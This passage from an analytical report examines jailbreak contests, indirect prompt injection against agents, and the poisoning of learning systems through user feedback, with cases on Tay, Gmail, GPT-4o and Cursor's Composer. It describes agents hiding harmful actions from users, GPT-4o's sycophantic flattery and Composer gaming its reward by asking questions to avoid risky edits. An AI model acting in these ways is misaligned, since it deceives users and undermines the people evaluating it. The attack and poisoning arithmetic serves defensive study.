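Interviews leave out people who would rather not explain themselves, but some of them appear in collections of real conversations. *RICoTA* (2025) uses conversations in which people tried to "tame and manipulate" Luda, a social chatbot. Its source dataset already had labels for the type of conversation and what the user was testing. The users seem to have both trusted and doubted Luda, and both loved and hated it. *RICoTA* argues that questionnaires and laboratory studies cannot fully capture these mixed feelings. People might test a companion chatbot to find out how it will treat them, but they are unlikely to test a county's tax assistant for that reason.

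Inie and colleagues describe two studies of jailbreaking. In one, Liu and colleagues took 78 jailbreaks from a website where people shared them and found that these could consistently get around ChatGPT's restrictions in 40 scenarios. In the other, Yu and colleagues asked 92 people of varied backgrounds to try jailbreaking. People with no special training managed it, though those who considered themselves more knowledgeable tended to do better. An operator can't use either study to estimate what share of its traffic will be hostile, because Liu and colleagues collected only jailbreaks and Yu and colleagues asked everybody to attempt one.

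Estimating how common testers are requires a count of all the traffic to a real service. In GOV.UK Chat's two pilots, an estimated 1.9% of questions were jailbreak attempts, but the share of people who made them could be quite different. About 10,800 people took part. If each of the 508 attempts came from a different person, 4.7% of users were testers, but if each tester tried ten times, only about 0.5% were. The difference matters for a system that learns from its traffic, because someone who sends ten messages supplies ten examples unless the operator limits how much each person can contribute.

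An average over several weeks can also hide a sudden rush, like the weekend of attempts on the Chevrolet dealer's bot. If that bot had been retraining every few hours on its latest conversations, the relevant figure would have been the share of attempts that weekend, even if there were few during the rest of the year.

### Public contests

Contests let researchers set the rules and count attempts and successes. At the hacker convention DEF CON 31 in August 2023, organisers invited the public to attack language models from eight companies. Mislove (2023), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, a statement from the White House science office, called it the first public event of its kind. Contestants had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. One task was to get a model to claim a qualification it did not have, such as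 being a licensed therapist. Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* reports 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations, an average of about nine each.

OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the summary of the organisers' report, which counts 2,244 participants. The data did not identify which company's model produced each answer. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied models with extra layers of protection. The results therefore cover a mixture of systems and cannot be used to rank the companies.

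Rumman Chowdhury, one of the report's writers, argued that public events bring in more diverse perspectives than the usual professional red team, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*. The participants included 220 community college students and others from organisations that seldom have a say in new technology, but they had all either come to a hacker convention themselves or been brought there.

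When DEF CON held a second contest in 2024, the organisers began requiring contestants to find flaws that the model card did not already mention, as CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes. A model card describes what a model should be good at and where it falls short. Under this rule, a single startling answer was no longer enough. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* welcomed the greater attention to process and rigour.

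Three other contests published both attempts and successes. For *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) gave 48 master's students in Rome two hours each to attack Minerva, a small language model that works mainly in Italian and English. The nine kinds of task included getting the model to show gender bias and getting it to reveal a hidden word.

The other two contests tested AI agents, which are language models that can also take actions such as sending an email or buying something. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the larger contest, which ran for a month in March and April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes and 22 models. The paper calls it the largest public red-teaming competition up to that point. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up that tested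 13 models against indirect prompt injection only.

| Contest | Testers | Attempts | Successes | What counted as a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giarrusso and colleagues | 48 | 1,364 conversations | 185 (13.6%) | The model did what the task asked for |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 (3.4%) | The agent broke one of its stated policies |
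| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 (3.2%) | In most scenarios, the agent did the harmful thing and its reply to the user hid this |

The success rates are hard to compare because they count different things. An attempt in Rome was a conversation with about three hostile messages on average, while in the follow-up contest it was a single interaction. Testers in the follow-up could also see the agent's answer before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They submitted 67,634 attacks, and 12.8% of those succeeded, compared with 3.2% of all attempts. The report on the larger contest gives both a 3.4% success rate and an average of 12.7%, apparently because the first counts attempts and the second counts user sessions.

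The choice of tasks affects the totals too. Attempts at one of the nine tasks in Rome, getting round an arbitrary restriction, succeeded 48% of the time, which raised the overall figure. Students who asked for what they wanted without using any technique succeeded in 7 of 110 conversations, or 6.4%. The famous "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks worked in 7 of 22, but with a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 53%.

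In the larger agent contest, attacks hidden in outside material had a success rate of 27.1% on the contest's own measure, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The difference matters most for assistants that open emails or browse the web.

### Why a contest rate is not a failure rate

Contestants volunteer, many are skilled, and there is a prize for succeeding, so a 3% success rate for attacks in a contest does not mean that 3% of a chatbot's answers to the public will be bad. In the follow-up contest, they could also see the whole conversation before the point of attack and knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single attack, and say that the results do not measure how often attacks happen in the real world.

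Multiplying the success rate of attacks by the share of questions that are attacks gives a rough rate for all traffic. If 1.9% of questions were attacks, as on GOV.UK Chat, and 3.2% of those attacks worked, about 6 questions in 10,000 would be successful attacks. This is only an illustration, because GOV.UK Chat recorded no successful attacks. The figure also leaves out failures that need no attack, such as New York's wrong answers about tips and cash.

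Contestants also keep trying. The average participant made roughly 900 attempts in the larger agent contest and 585 in the follow-up. If each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that all of *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With a 1% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Someone would need 69 attempts for an even chance and 299 for a 95% chance. The next table repeats the calculation for the 1% example and for three rates from the follow-up contest. Those rates were 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant, and 3.2% overall.

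| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 3.2% | 28% | 96% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts are not independent. A tester who learns from each refusal does better than the formula predicts, while one who repeats a hopeless message may do much worse. Testers also differ in skill. If a tenth of them have a 10% chance per attempt and the rest have none, the average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts each, only about 10% of testers will have succeeded at least once, compared with the 63% the formula predicts.

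The contest data suggest that skill was this uneven. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few participants had a disproportionate effect on the results. They identified five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios, and four of those groups each came from a single person. The largest group worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes to the wording. Once someone posts an attack like that, people with no skill can use it, which raises everyone else's success rate.

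Chance also affects whether an attack works. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same model, some failed. So an operator who tries a reported jailbreak once and closes the case after a refusal may be making a mistake.

The larger contest's most alarming result should be read with similar caution. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that most agents broke their policies in nearly all of the tested behaviours within 10 to 100 queries. The organisers got this result by replaying attacks from a set of 4,700, all chosen because they had already worked against some model. The result therefore shows what an attacker with a good collection of attacks could do, and a curious resident starting from nothing would need many more tries.

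Contests are better for comparing models under similar pressure. In the follow-up, most models faced 130 to 160 attackers, who did not know which model they were attacking, and the highest attack success rate was seventeen times the lowest. Even the most resistant model failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main contest. An operator that chose it would face fewer successful attacks but would still need to plan for some.

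### Telling testers apart

Suppose someone asks a county's AI assistant how to hide a new garage from the property assessor. The same sentence could come from someone who wants to hide a garage, a resident who wants to know what the law allows, a journalist checking whether the assistant will help with fraud, or a student playing one of the games that people described to Inie and colleagues.

One interviewee defined red teaming as getting a model to do something that you want but its creators do not. On this definition, whether a message is an attack depends on what the creators wanted, which the user may not know. Inie and colleagues found that the line between intended and adversarial use was often unclear. Audits can also be hard to distinguish from attacks. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) quotes a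 definition of an algorithm audit as "repeatedly querying an algorithm and observing its output" to draw conclusions about how it works, which an attacker looking for a weakness also does.

The report on DEF CON 31 found that the most successful strategies were hard to tell from ordinary ways of instructing a model. It also pointed out that people talk to a chatbot more conversationally than they search the web. They mention their preferences and personal circumstances, which can accidentally steer the model towards the answer they want to hear, even if it is false. These users don't know they are testing anything, but their conversations may look like those of hackers who steer the model on purpose.

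One small test suggests that software does not solve the problem. Giarrusso and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the users' side of 91 conversations in which a jailbreak had succeeded, and asked whether each user was attempting one. It recognised 65.9% of the attempts, and 78.0% when the instructions included the researchers' own classification of jailbreak techniques. The test left out some of the hardest conversations to classify, because the researchers had removed attempts to extract hidden words or instructions, where judging malicious intent was subjective.

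All 91 conversations were attacks, so the test does not measure how often GPT-5 would wrongly flag an innocent user. Such false alarms could easily outnumber correct detections, because most traffic is innocent. If 2% of 100,000 messages were attacks, a detector that caught 78% of the attacks would flag 1,560 of them. If it also flagged 1% of the 98,000 innocent messages, those 980 false alarms would make up nearly two-fifths of all its alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would flag 4,900 innocent messages, and about three-quarters of its alarms would be false.

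Even if operators could detect jailbreaks perfectly, they would not know why people had tried them. They can also look at how many messages an account sends, how new it is and whether several accounts are sending the same thing. These are useful signs of a coordinated effort, but a group of concerned users may behave in much the same way. The people who tested Twitter's cropping posted large numbers of nearly identical pictures, and their tests helped the company. Reporting the flaw is better evidence of good intentions, but by then the system may already have trained on the conversation.

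An operator can often judge whether an answer was acceptable without knowing why the user asked for it, but the user's rating of the answer is harder to interpret. A student who presses thumbs up because a forbidden answer was funny supplies the same training example as someone who presses it to teach the system to give more of them.

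## What happened when deployed systems learned from their users

Companies rarely publish what their systems have learned from users. In four cases, the company either explained what happened in some detail or left enough public evidence for outsiders to work out part of it. People deliberately tried to corrupt Microsoft's chatbot Tay and Google's spam filter. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Cursor's Composer learned bad behavior from people who, as far as either company reports, were just using the product.

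### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016, on Twitter and two messaging apps. Tay wrote like a teenage girl, and Microsoft wanted it to get better at conversation by talking to people. On launch day, one of its developers said that Tay got smarter the more you talked to it (Walker, 2016). It sent more than 96,000 tweets, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016). Some of them denied the Holocaust or praised Hitler. Microsoft deleted many of the offensive tweets, blocked users who had prompted them, and took the bot offline after about 16 hours.

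Because Tay posted in public, journalists were writing about its failure within a day. When The Verge searched Tay's tweets, it found that many of the worst were copies of what users had typed. Tay repeated text word for word when a user told it to. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, a security blogger's analysis that quotes this finding, adds that the user could then publish a screenshot of Tay's last message alone, with no sign of who had supplied the words. Many journalists blamed learning instead, as in The Verge's headline *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016).

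Microsoft's chatbot Tay had a function that repeated whatever users dictated, which required no learning. A chatbot that never learned from its users would have posted the same abuse if it had this function, and Microsoft could have stopped the abuse by removing the function. Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student at George Mason University, claims in his blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) to have looked at tens of thousands of Tay's tweets and found that the objectionable ones were almost always dictated. He also found people discussing the trick on the message board 4chan, in a thread that began on the day of the launch. He argued that Tay ran partly on an old open-source library of hand-written conversation rules, and that Microsoft's staff had forgotten to remove the repeating rule. Microsoft has not confirmed this.

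Tay also wrote offensive things that users had not dictated. When a reporter for MIT Technology Review teased it about its taste in music, it replied with an offensive remark about Taylor Swift. In another conversation, someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay mentioned Hitler in its answer. CNNMoney reported that some users had found a way to get the bot to agree with hateful statements rather than just repeat them.

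Tay may have learned these replies after its launch, but Microsoft had built it from public data that may have contained similar remarks. Tay could also have repeated words from earlier in the same conversation. Showing that users had taught it would require finding an idea that one group of people gave Tay and that it later repeated, unprompted, to someone else. Microsoft could look for this in its records, but outsiders had little more than the tweets.

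Microsoft's explanation changed over two days. Its first statement said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (quoted in Ingram, 2016). A second statement dropped that sentence and blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", according to Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*. On the Friday, Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), called the episode a coordinated attack and admitted a "critical oversight" in preparing for it. The company has therefore confirmed that it designed Tay to learn, that users acted together, and that it had overlooked their method. Nobody outside Microsoft has established how much of the abuse Tay had learned, which Quartz called unclear at the time.

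Microsoft said it had cleaned and filtered the public data behind Tay, but CNNMoney noted that the same filtering did not seem to cover what the bot learned afterwards. This is an inference from Tay's behaviour, but if it is right, Microsoft checked the training data once, before launch, and then let strangers add to it.

Microsoft's earlier chatbot XiaoIce worked in a similar way to Tay, and 40 million people in China were using it without trouble. Microsoft may have taken this as evidence that the design was safe, but it mainly showed how the design behaved with XiaoIce's users. The AI analyst Azeem Azhar said that Tay should have refused to discuss certain words from the start, and other critics said it should never have been able to repeat comments. But users can also abuse word filters. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), Microsoft's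 later guidance for its own engineers, warns that trolls can misuse a chosen word until the system bans it, which then shuts out innocent users whose names match the word.

A week after withdrawing Tay, Microsoft accidentally put it back online during a test. Tay posted tweets in rapid succession until the company made its profile private (Fortune, 2016).

### Gmail and false "not spam" reports

Spam filters learned from users' clicks long before chatbots did, and attackers can make money by beating them. In *The War Against Spam* (2007), Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen explained how Gmail's filter learned from clicks. Gmail counted the spam and legitimate mail from each source, such as an internet address or a domain, using both automatic classifiers and users' clicks on "Report Spam" or "Not Spam". It turned these counts into a reputation score for each source and immediately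 labelled all mail from very low-scoring sources as spam.

A reputation could change very quickly in some circumstances. This was necessary because a phishing campaign aimed at one bank's customers could change its source and wording every hour, and the filter had to catch up after seeing only a few examples. But a filter that adapts within the hour to a few honest reports will adapt just as fast to a few false ones, a trade-off that Barreno and colleagues had described a year earlier.

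Gmail's engineers had trouble with honest users too, because most of them reported nothing. Users give feedback only when the filter makes a mistake, and many don't even then. If fewer than half the recipients of a new kind of spam report it, and the training process treats every unreported message as legitimate, most of that spam enters the training data as examples of good mail. Taylor and colleagues used several rules of thumb to avoid this.

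Users corrected messages wrongly marked as spam even less often, since many rarely looked in their spam folders. That probably helps an attacker. When a spammer's account marks a spam message as "not spam", that false report may be the only one the filter gets, because few honest recipients will see their own copies, and those who do have no reason to correct a message that is already in the right folder.

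Google could have encouraged more honest corrections by sorting each spam folder with the least suspicious messages first. Taylor and colleagues decided against it because spammers regularly send test messages to their own accounts and would have learned how close each came to getting through.

By 2011 spammers were manipulating the user votes that spam filters learned from. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at a large, unnamed webmail provider. Spammers had taken over ordinary people's accounts and used automated programs to vote "not spam" on their own messages. These votes caused the filter to mislabel spam as legitimate, so the spammers' addresses could keep sending for longer. Existing detection methods missed these accounts. The researchers grouped accounts by voting behaviour, found 1.1 million that criminals might be controlling,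 and reported a false-positive rate of 0.17% for their method.

Google later reported the same tactic. Bursztein (2018), who led Google's anti-abuse research team, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to skew Gmail's filter. They made at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not report whether any of these attempts affected the filter. They may have achieved little, because Gmail combined several classifiers with a reputation system, and a spammer who skewed one of these would still have had to get past the rest.

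A laboratory result suggests how much damage such campaigns could do to a less protected filter. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes filter useless by controlling only 1% of the messages it trained on. At a service that handles many millions of messages a day, 1% could mean tens of thousands. No individual could send that many by hand, but someone with a few hundred thousand stolen accounts could do it easily. Bursztein describes an active black market in accounts, which he attributes largely to the limits that companies place on what each account can do.

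He also describes attackers who used feedback to hurt someone else. In 2017, a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in the app stores. He advises assuming that people will use any feedback mechanism to attack legitimate users, and never letting reports lead directly to a penalty.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It told people what they wanted to hear, flattering them and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's two accounts of the episode mention no attacker. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million.

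OpenAI trained each update to the model before releasing it, so the model was not learning while it talked to people. It had received five major updates since May 2024, about one every two or three months. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. Engineers train the model on examples of ideal responses, then use reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the engineers decide how much weight each one gets.

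The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT's users, along with changes to make better use of the model's memory and of more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

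Some invented numbers show how a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose that the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the ratings have weight *w* and the primary signal has the remaining 1 − *w*, the total scores are

candid: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

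The candid answer scores higher as long as *w* is below one third. Above that, training pushes the model towards flattery, even though the primary signal still measures the same thing. This may also explain why each change looked good by itself. If two changes each moved a fifth of the weight towards signals that favour agreement, each would stay below one third alone, but together they would exceed it. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

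OpenAI tested the update in several ways before releasing it. Tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to some users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, even though its published principles for the model discouraged it.

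Managers had to weigh good numbers against the unease of a few experienced people. They released the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the new model had just been trained to earn better ratings. A good result showed that the training had worked but gave little independent evidence that the answers were better. The safety tests mostly checked for harm that a malicious user could cause directly, so a model that was too agreeable with ordinary users could pass all of them.

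OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Staff monitored usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as OpenAI intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the effect. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users' reactions were part of the cause, because people who had tried the model briefly in the A/B test liked it, but reactions from a much larger group helped reveal the problem within days.

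OpenAI's first explanation fits this pattern. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone who asks whether to quit a job can rate a supportive answer at once but learns only months later whether the advice was good, so even an honest rating can be a poor guide.

OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, to add tests for sycophancy, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good. It did not say it would stop using ratings, and in the spring of 2025 it still described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as part of how it teaches its models to apply its principles.

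### Composer's five-hour loop

Cursor's loop for Composer runs much faster. A company that released a new model every five hours could have released about fourteen in the three days between the end of OpenAI's rollout and the start of its rollback.

Cursor adopted the method because it had found people hard to simulate. Developers usually train a coding model in artificial environments, where software imitates the computer the model will work on. Jackson and colleagues say it is much easier to imitate the computer than the person giving the instructions, and any mistake in the imitation affects what the model learns. Training with real users requires no imitation. In an A/B test, the method produced the small improvements described earlier, with more edits kept and fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and cut Composer's response time by 10.3%.

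As with Tab, Cursor releases each version quickly because it needs data from the current model. Older data makes it more likely that training will push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Individual reactions are also very noisy, so each update needs a large batch of them. Having many users and a fast release process makes it easier to collect enough data from the current model.

Composer's two problem behaviors, sending broken commands and asking questions to avoid risky edits, came from faults in how Cursor scored the model's work. The second was harder to spot because asking a question is often right. Cursor wanted Composer to ask when a request was ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged asking, however rarely the model edited code. Jackson and colleagues say the rate of edits would have fallen steeply if staff had not caught the behavior through monitoring.

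The share of edits that users keep is a common measure of quality, but it can make a model look better when it is only avoiding risky tasks by asking questions. Imagine 100 tasks, of which 80 are easy and 20 are risky. If users keep 90% of the easy edits and 40% of the risky ones, they keep 72 plus 8, or 80% of all edits. If the model asks questions instead of attempting the risky tasks, users keep 72 of 80 edits. The share rises to 90%, but users lose eight edits they would have kept. An operator therefore has to watch the total number of kept edits as well as the share. Cursor's Tab model does well on this check. It made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate, so the number of accepted suggestions would have stayed about the same for equal traffic (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

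Jackson and colleagues argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, a model that earns more of it must be better. GPT-4o shows how much this argument depends on that condition. Programmers may be better able to judge a model's output than people seeking personal advice, because code that doesn't work will often fail soon after they accept it. But they can keep an edit with a security flaw that nobody notices for a year. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, so the loop would count that edit as a success.

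Cursor reports no attack on the loop by its users and does not discuss the possibility. An attack could become easier if the company builds the versions of Composer it is exploring for particular organisations or kinds of work, because these would learn from far fewer people. In the earlier example with Tab's simplified reward, testers needed to send more than a sixth of the requests in a situation to stop the model's suggestions there. In a team of ten who used the tool equally often, that would take two people.

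### Evidence of poisoning through ratings

None of these cases is a confirmed example of users poisoning a deployed language model through ratings. To confirm one, an operator would need to show that people gave ratings to change the model, that those ratings were used in training, and that they changed its behaviour. Ramachandran and colleagues came closest in their work on spam filters, where they found the hostile votes and described their effect. Tay had hostile users, but it is unclear whether their messages were used to train it. GPT-4o was trained partly on ratings, which probably contributed to the harm, but OpenAI gives no sign that anyone was trying to cause it.

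The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Tay's abuse was visible to everyone on Twitter, but ratings are private, and their effects may appear weeks later in a new version along with many other changes. Even with full access to its own data, OpenAI could say only that it believed the combination of changes was responsible. Tracing a change in behaviour to a few thousand dishonest raters would be harder. In 2019, Marshall and colleagues called data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning, partly because there was no standard way to detect it. They told Microsoft's engineers to ask how they would detect tampering with their data, and whether they could trace a problem to where it entered.

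Harm from honest feedback is better documented than harm from attacks, although OpenAI has not estimated how many people the April update hurt. Honest feedback also has a scale that attackers lack. Suppose that honest users would give a thumbs up to 70% of candid answers and 70% of flattering ones. Attackers who always reward flattery and always punish candour would have to supply 8% of the ratings, or 80,000 in every million, to open a gap of eight percentage points in favour of flattery. If honest users instead approve of flattering answers eight percentage points more often than candid ones, the same gap appears without any attackers, and the operator has no suspicious accounts to find.

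## Theory: how far a few users can move a system that learns

Nobody has confirmed a case of users poisoning a chatbot through its ratings, but we can calculate how many hostile users it would take to poison simpler learning systems. For example, a system might stop giving an answer when fewer than 60% of the answer's ratings are approvals. If an answer has 8,000 approvals in 10,000 ratings, or 80%, adding *h* disapprovals lowers its approval rate to 8,000/(10,000 + *h*), which drops below 60% once *h* reaches 3,334. An answer with 24 approvals in 30 ratings also starts at 80%, but 11 disapprovals lower it to 24/41, or 58.5%.

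In general, if an answer has *n* honest ratings, a share *p* of them are approvals and the threshold is *t*, the attackers need more than

*n*(*p* − *t*)/*t*

ratings. In both examples this is a third of *n*, so the attackers must supply just over a quarter of all the ratings on that answer. The system's total traffic does not appear in the formula. On a service that collects a million ratings a day, 11 hostile ratings are about 0.001% of the total, yet they can remove an answer that only 30 other people have rated.

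Attackers can promote a bad answer in the same way. If 12 of 30 honest users approve of it, 15 hostile approvals raise its rating from 40% to 60%. Chatbots run by public bodies may be especially vulnerable, because people ask them about many different things and each answer therefore gets few ratings. New York's bot received 70 ratings in two months, so at most two of its answers could have had 30 each.

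A few more honest ratings would restore the answer that 11 attackers removed, but only if the system still showed it to people.

### Slow drift

An operator might try to keep out hostile data by discarding anything unusual. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses how attackers can get round such a filter if the filter also learns. The filter in the paper protects a web server. It turns each request into a point (a list of numbers) and accepts the point only if it lies within a distance *r* of the mean of the points accepted so far. It then updates the mean to include the new point.

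The attackers want the filter to accept something far outside this radius. They can't alter old data, but they can send new points, and Kloft and Laskov assume that the attackers know the current mean. Their best move is to place each point at the edge of the accepted region, on the side facing their target. Each point is within the rule, so the filter accepts it. The mean then moves a little and the region moves with it, so the next point can lie a little further out.

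If the filter keeps all its data, each step is smaller than the one before. Adding a point at distance *r* to a set of *m* points moves the mean by *r*/(*m* + 1). Starting from *n* honest points, *i* hostile ones therefore move it by a total of *D* radii, where

*D* = 1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *i*) < ln(1 + *i*/*n*)

and ln is the natural logarithm. The inequality holds because each fraction 1/(*n* + *k*) is smaller than the area under the curve 1/*x* between *n* + *k* − 1 and *n* + *k*, and those areas add up to the logarithm. Rearranging it shows that the attackers need more than *n*(e^*D* − 1) points. Nelson and Joseph had found this exponential growth in 2006.

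The filter can instead hold *n* constant by dropping something whenever it accepts a new point. In the version that is easiest to analyse, each new point displaces an average one, so every hostile point moves the mean by the same amount, *r*/*n*. After *i* points the mean has moved *i*/*n* radii, and the attackers need only *nD* points. For *n* = 1,000, the difference grows quickly with the distance:

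| Shift in the mean | Hostile points if the filter keeps all data | Hostile points if each displaces an average one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,719 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | 6,390 | 2,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |

A filter that drops a random point behaves, on average, as the last column shows. Kloft and Laskov reach the same pessimistic conclusion for a filter that drops its oldest point. On their assumptions, this filter is even weaker at first, because the points it drops come from around the original mean, well behind the current one. Once 1,000 hostile points have replaced all the honest ones, the mean has moved about 1.7 radii (1.001^1000 − 1), compared with 1 radius when the filter drops average points.

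Kloft and Laskov also tried dropping the old point nearest to the new one, which keeps the remaining data more varied. In simulations, the attackers still made steady progress, and they moved faster when the points had more dimensions. On real web traffic, with 250 training requests and 20 kinds of attack, the mean moved about half as fast as it would have if the filter had dropped average points.

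Keeping all the data is safer, but Kloft and Laskov (2010) consider it unrealistic for a system that has to follow changes in its data, in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, a shorter version of the same work. Once a filter holds 20,000 points, a new one moves the mean by about a twenty-thousandth of its distance from the mean, whether it comes from an attacker or an honest user whose needs have changed. Cursor wants fresh data from the current model, so its loops are closer to the filter that discards old data. A larger window slows attackers down in proportion to its size, but it also makes the system less adaptable, as Barreno and colleagues described.

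These counts assume that all the new data is hostile. In practice honest data keeps arriving and pulls the mean back. If a share *s* of the new points is hostile and the rest centre on the original mean, each new point shifts the mean by an average of

[*s* − (1 − *s*)*D*]/*n*

radii. The attackers' push, *s*, stays the same, while the pull of the honest points grows as the mean moves away from them. Push and pull balance at *D* = *s*/(1 − *s*), and on average the mean goes no further, however long the attack lasts. Attackers who supply 5% of the data can shift it by only about 0.05 radii. To shift it by three radii, they would have to supply 75%.

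This protection weakens if the mean moves so far that the filter rejects honest points, because those points then no longer pull the mean back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a second safeguard, in which the operator stops the learning and restores a safe version once the false alarm rate passes a set limit. With 5% hostile data and a 1% limit on false alarms, the average shift stays below about 0.06 radii. For a chatbot, though, the relevant share of hostile data may again be the share on one topic.

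### Limits on each user's influence

Developers can also limit how much any one user contributes. A system that trains on many users can calculate a list of small changes to the model's parameters for each user, called an update, and apply the average of these updates. Before averaging, the developer can scale any update with a magnitude above *C* down to *C*.

Now let attackers take over *k* of *N* accounts. At worst, each of these accounts switches from an update of length *C* in one direction to an update of length *C* in the opposite direction, a difference of 2*C*. The other accounts don't change, and the system divides the total by *N*, so the average moves by at most

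2*kC*/*N*.

If *C* is the largest update one user can make, ten attackers among 10,000 users can move the average update by at most 0.002*C*. That is tiny compared with *C*, but it may not be tiny compared with the average itself, because honest users want different things and many of their updates cancel out.

The formula counts accounts, so one person with 1,000 accounts has the same influence as 1,000 people. Attackers can also open new accounts instead of taking over old ones. If they add *m* accounts, the average moves by at most 2*mC*/(*N* + *m*). With 10,000 honest users and 10,000 fake ones, this limit is *C*, which is too high to give much protection. The spammers whom Ramachandran and colleagues studied may have controlled 1.1 million accounts. A cap on each account's influence therefore protects a system only if the operator also makes accounts hard to get.

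Small shifts can also add up over many rounds of training. If the system adds each average update directly to the parameters, ten attackers who push in the same direction each time can move the parameters by up to 0.002*C* a round, or up to *C* after 500 rounds. At one round every five hours, 500 rounds would take about three and a half months. Honest users may pull the model back, as they do in the drift calculation, but nothing may oppose the attack on a subject they never raise.

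One defence is to look for accounts that keep pushing the system in the same direction. Honest updates vary from round to round, and much of this variation cancels out when the operator averages each account's updates across rounds. If the random variation has a standard deviation of 1, a steady push of 0.3 is easy to miss in a single round. Averaging over 100 independent rounds reduces the standard deviation to 0.1, while the push stays at 0.3. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) applies this idea, called momentum, to models that many computers train together when some of them may send anything.

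The defence relies on following the same participants over time. In a simulation for *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024), the hostile role passed between three computers over 3,000 rounds, and training drifted towards worse solutions even with momentum. An attacker with thousands of accounts could try something similar by using each only briefly.

Some training methods limit each rater's influence much less. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies a group of people who compare pairs of outputs and may lie to get a system they like better. For one published method, the paper constructs a case in which a single liar makes the result almost as bad as possible, however large the group. The liar disagrees with everyone else and pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. The way the method combines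 ratings gives the liar great influence over the result because of this exaggeration.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that any method that always makes honesty each rater's best choice achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/*k* of the total benefit that the best system would bring the group. They derive this from a theorem that a voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options if it never rewards lying.

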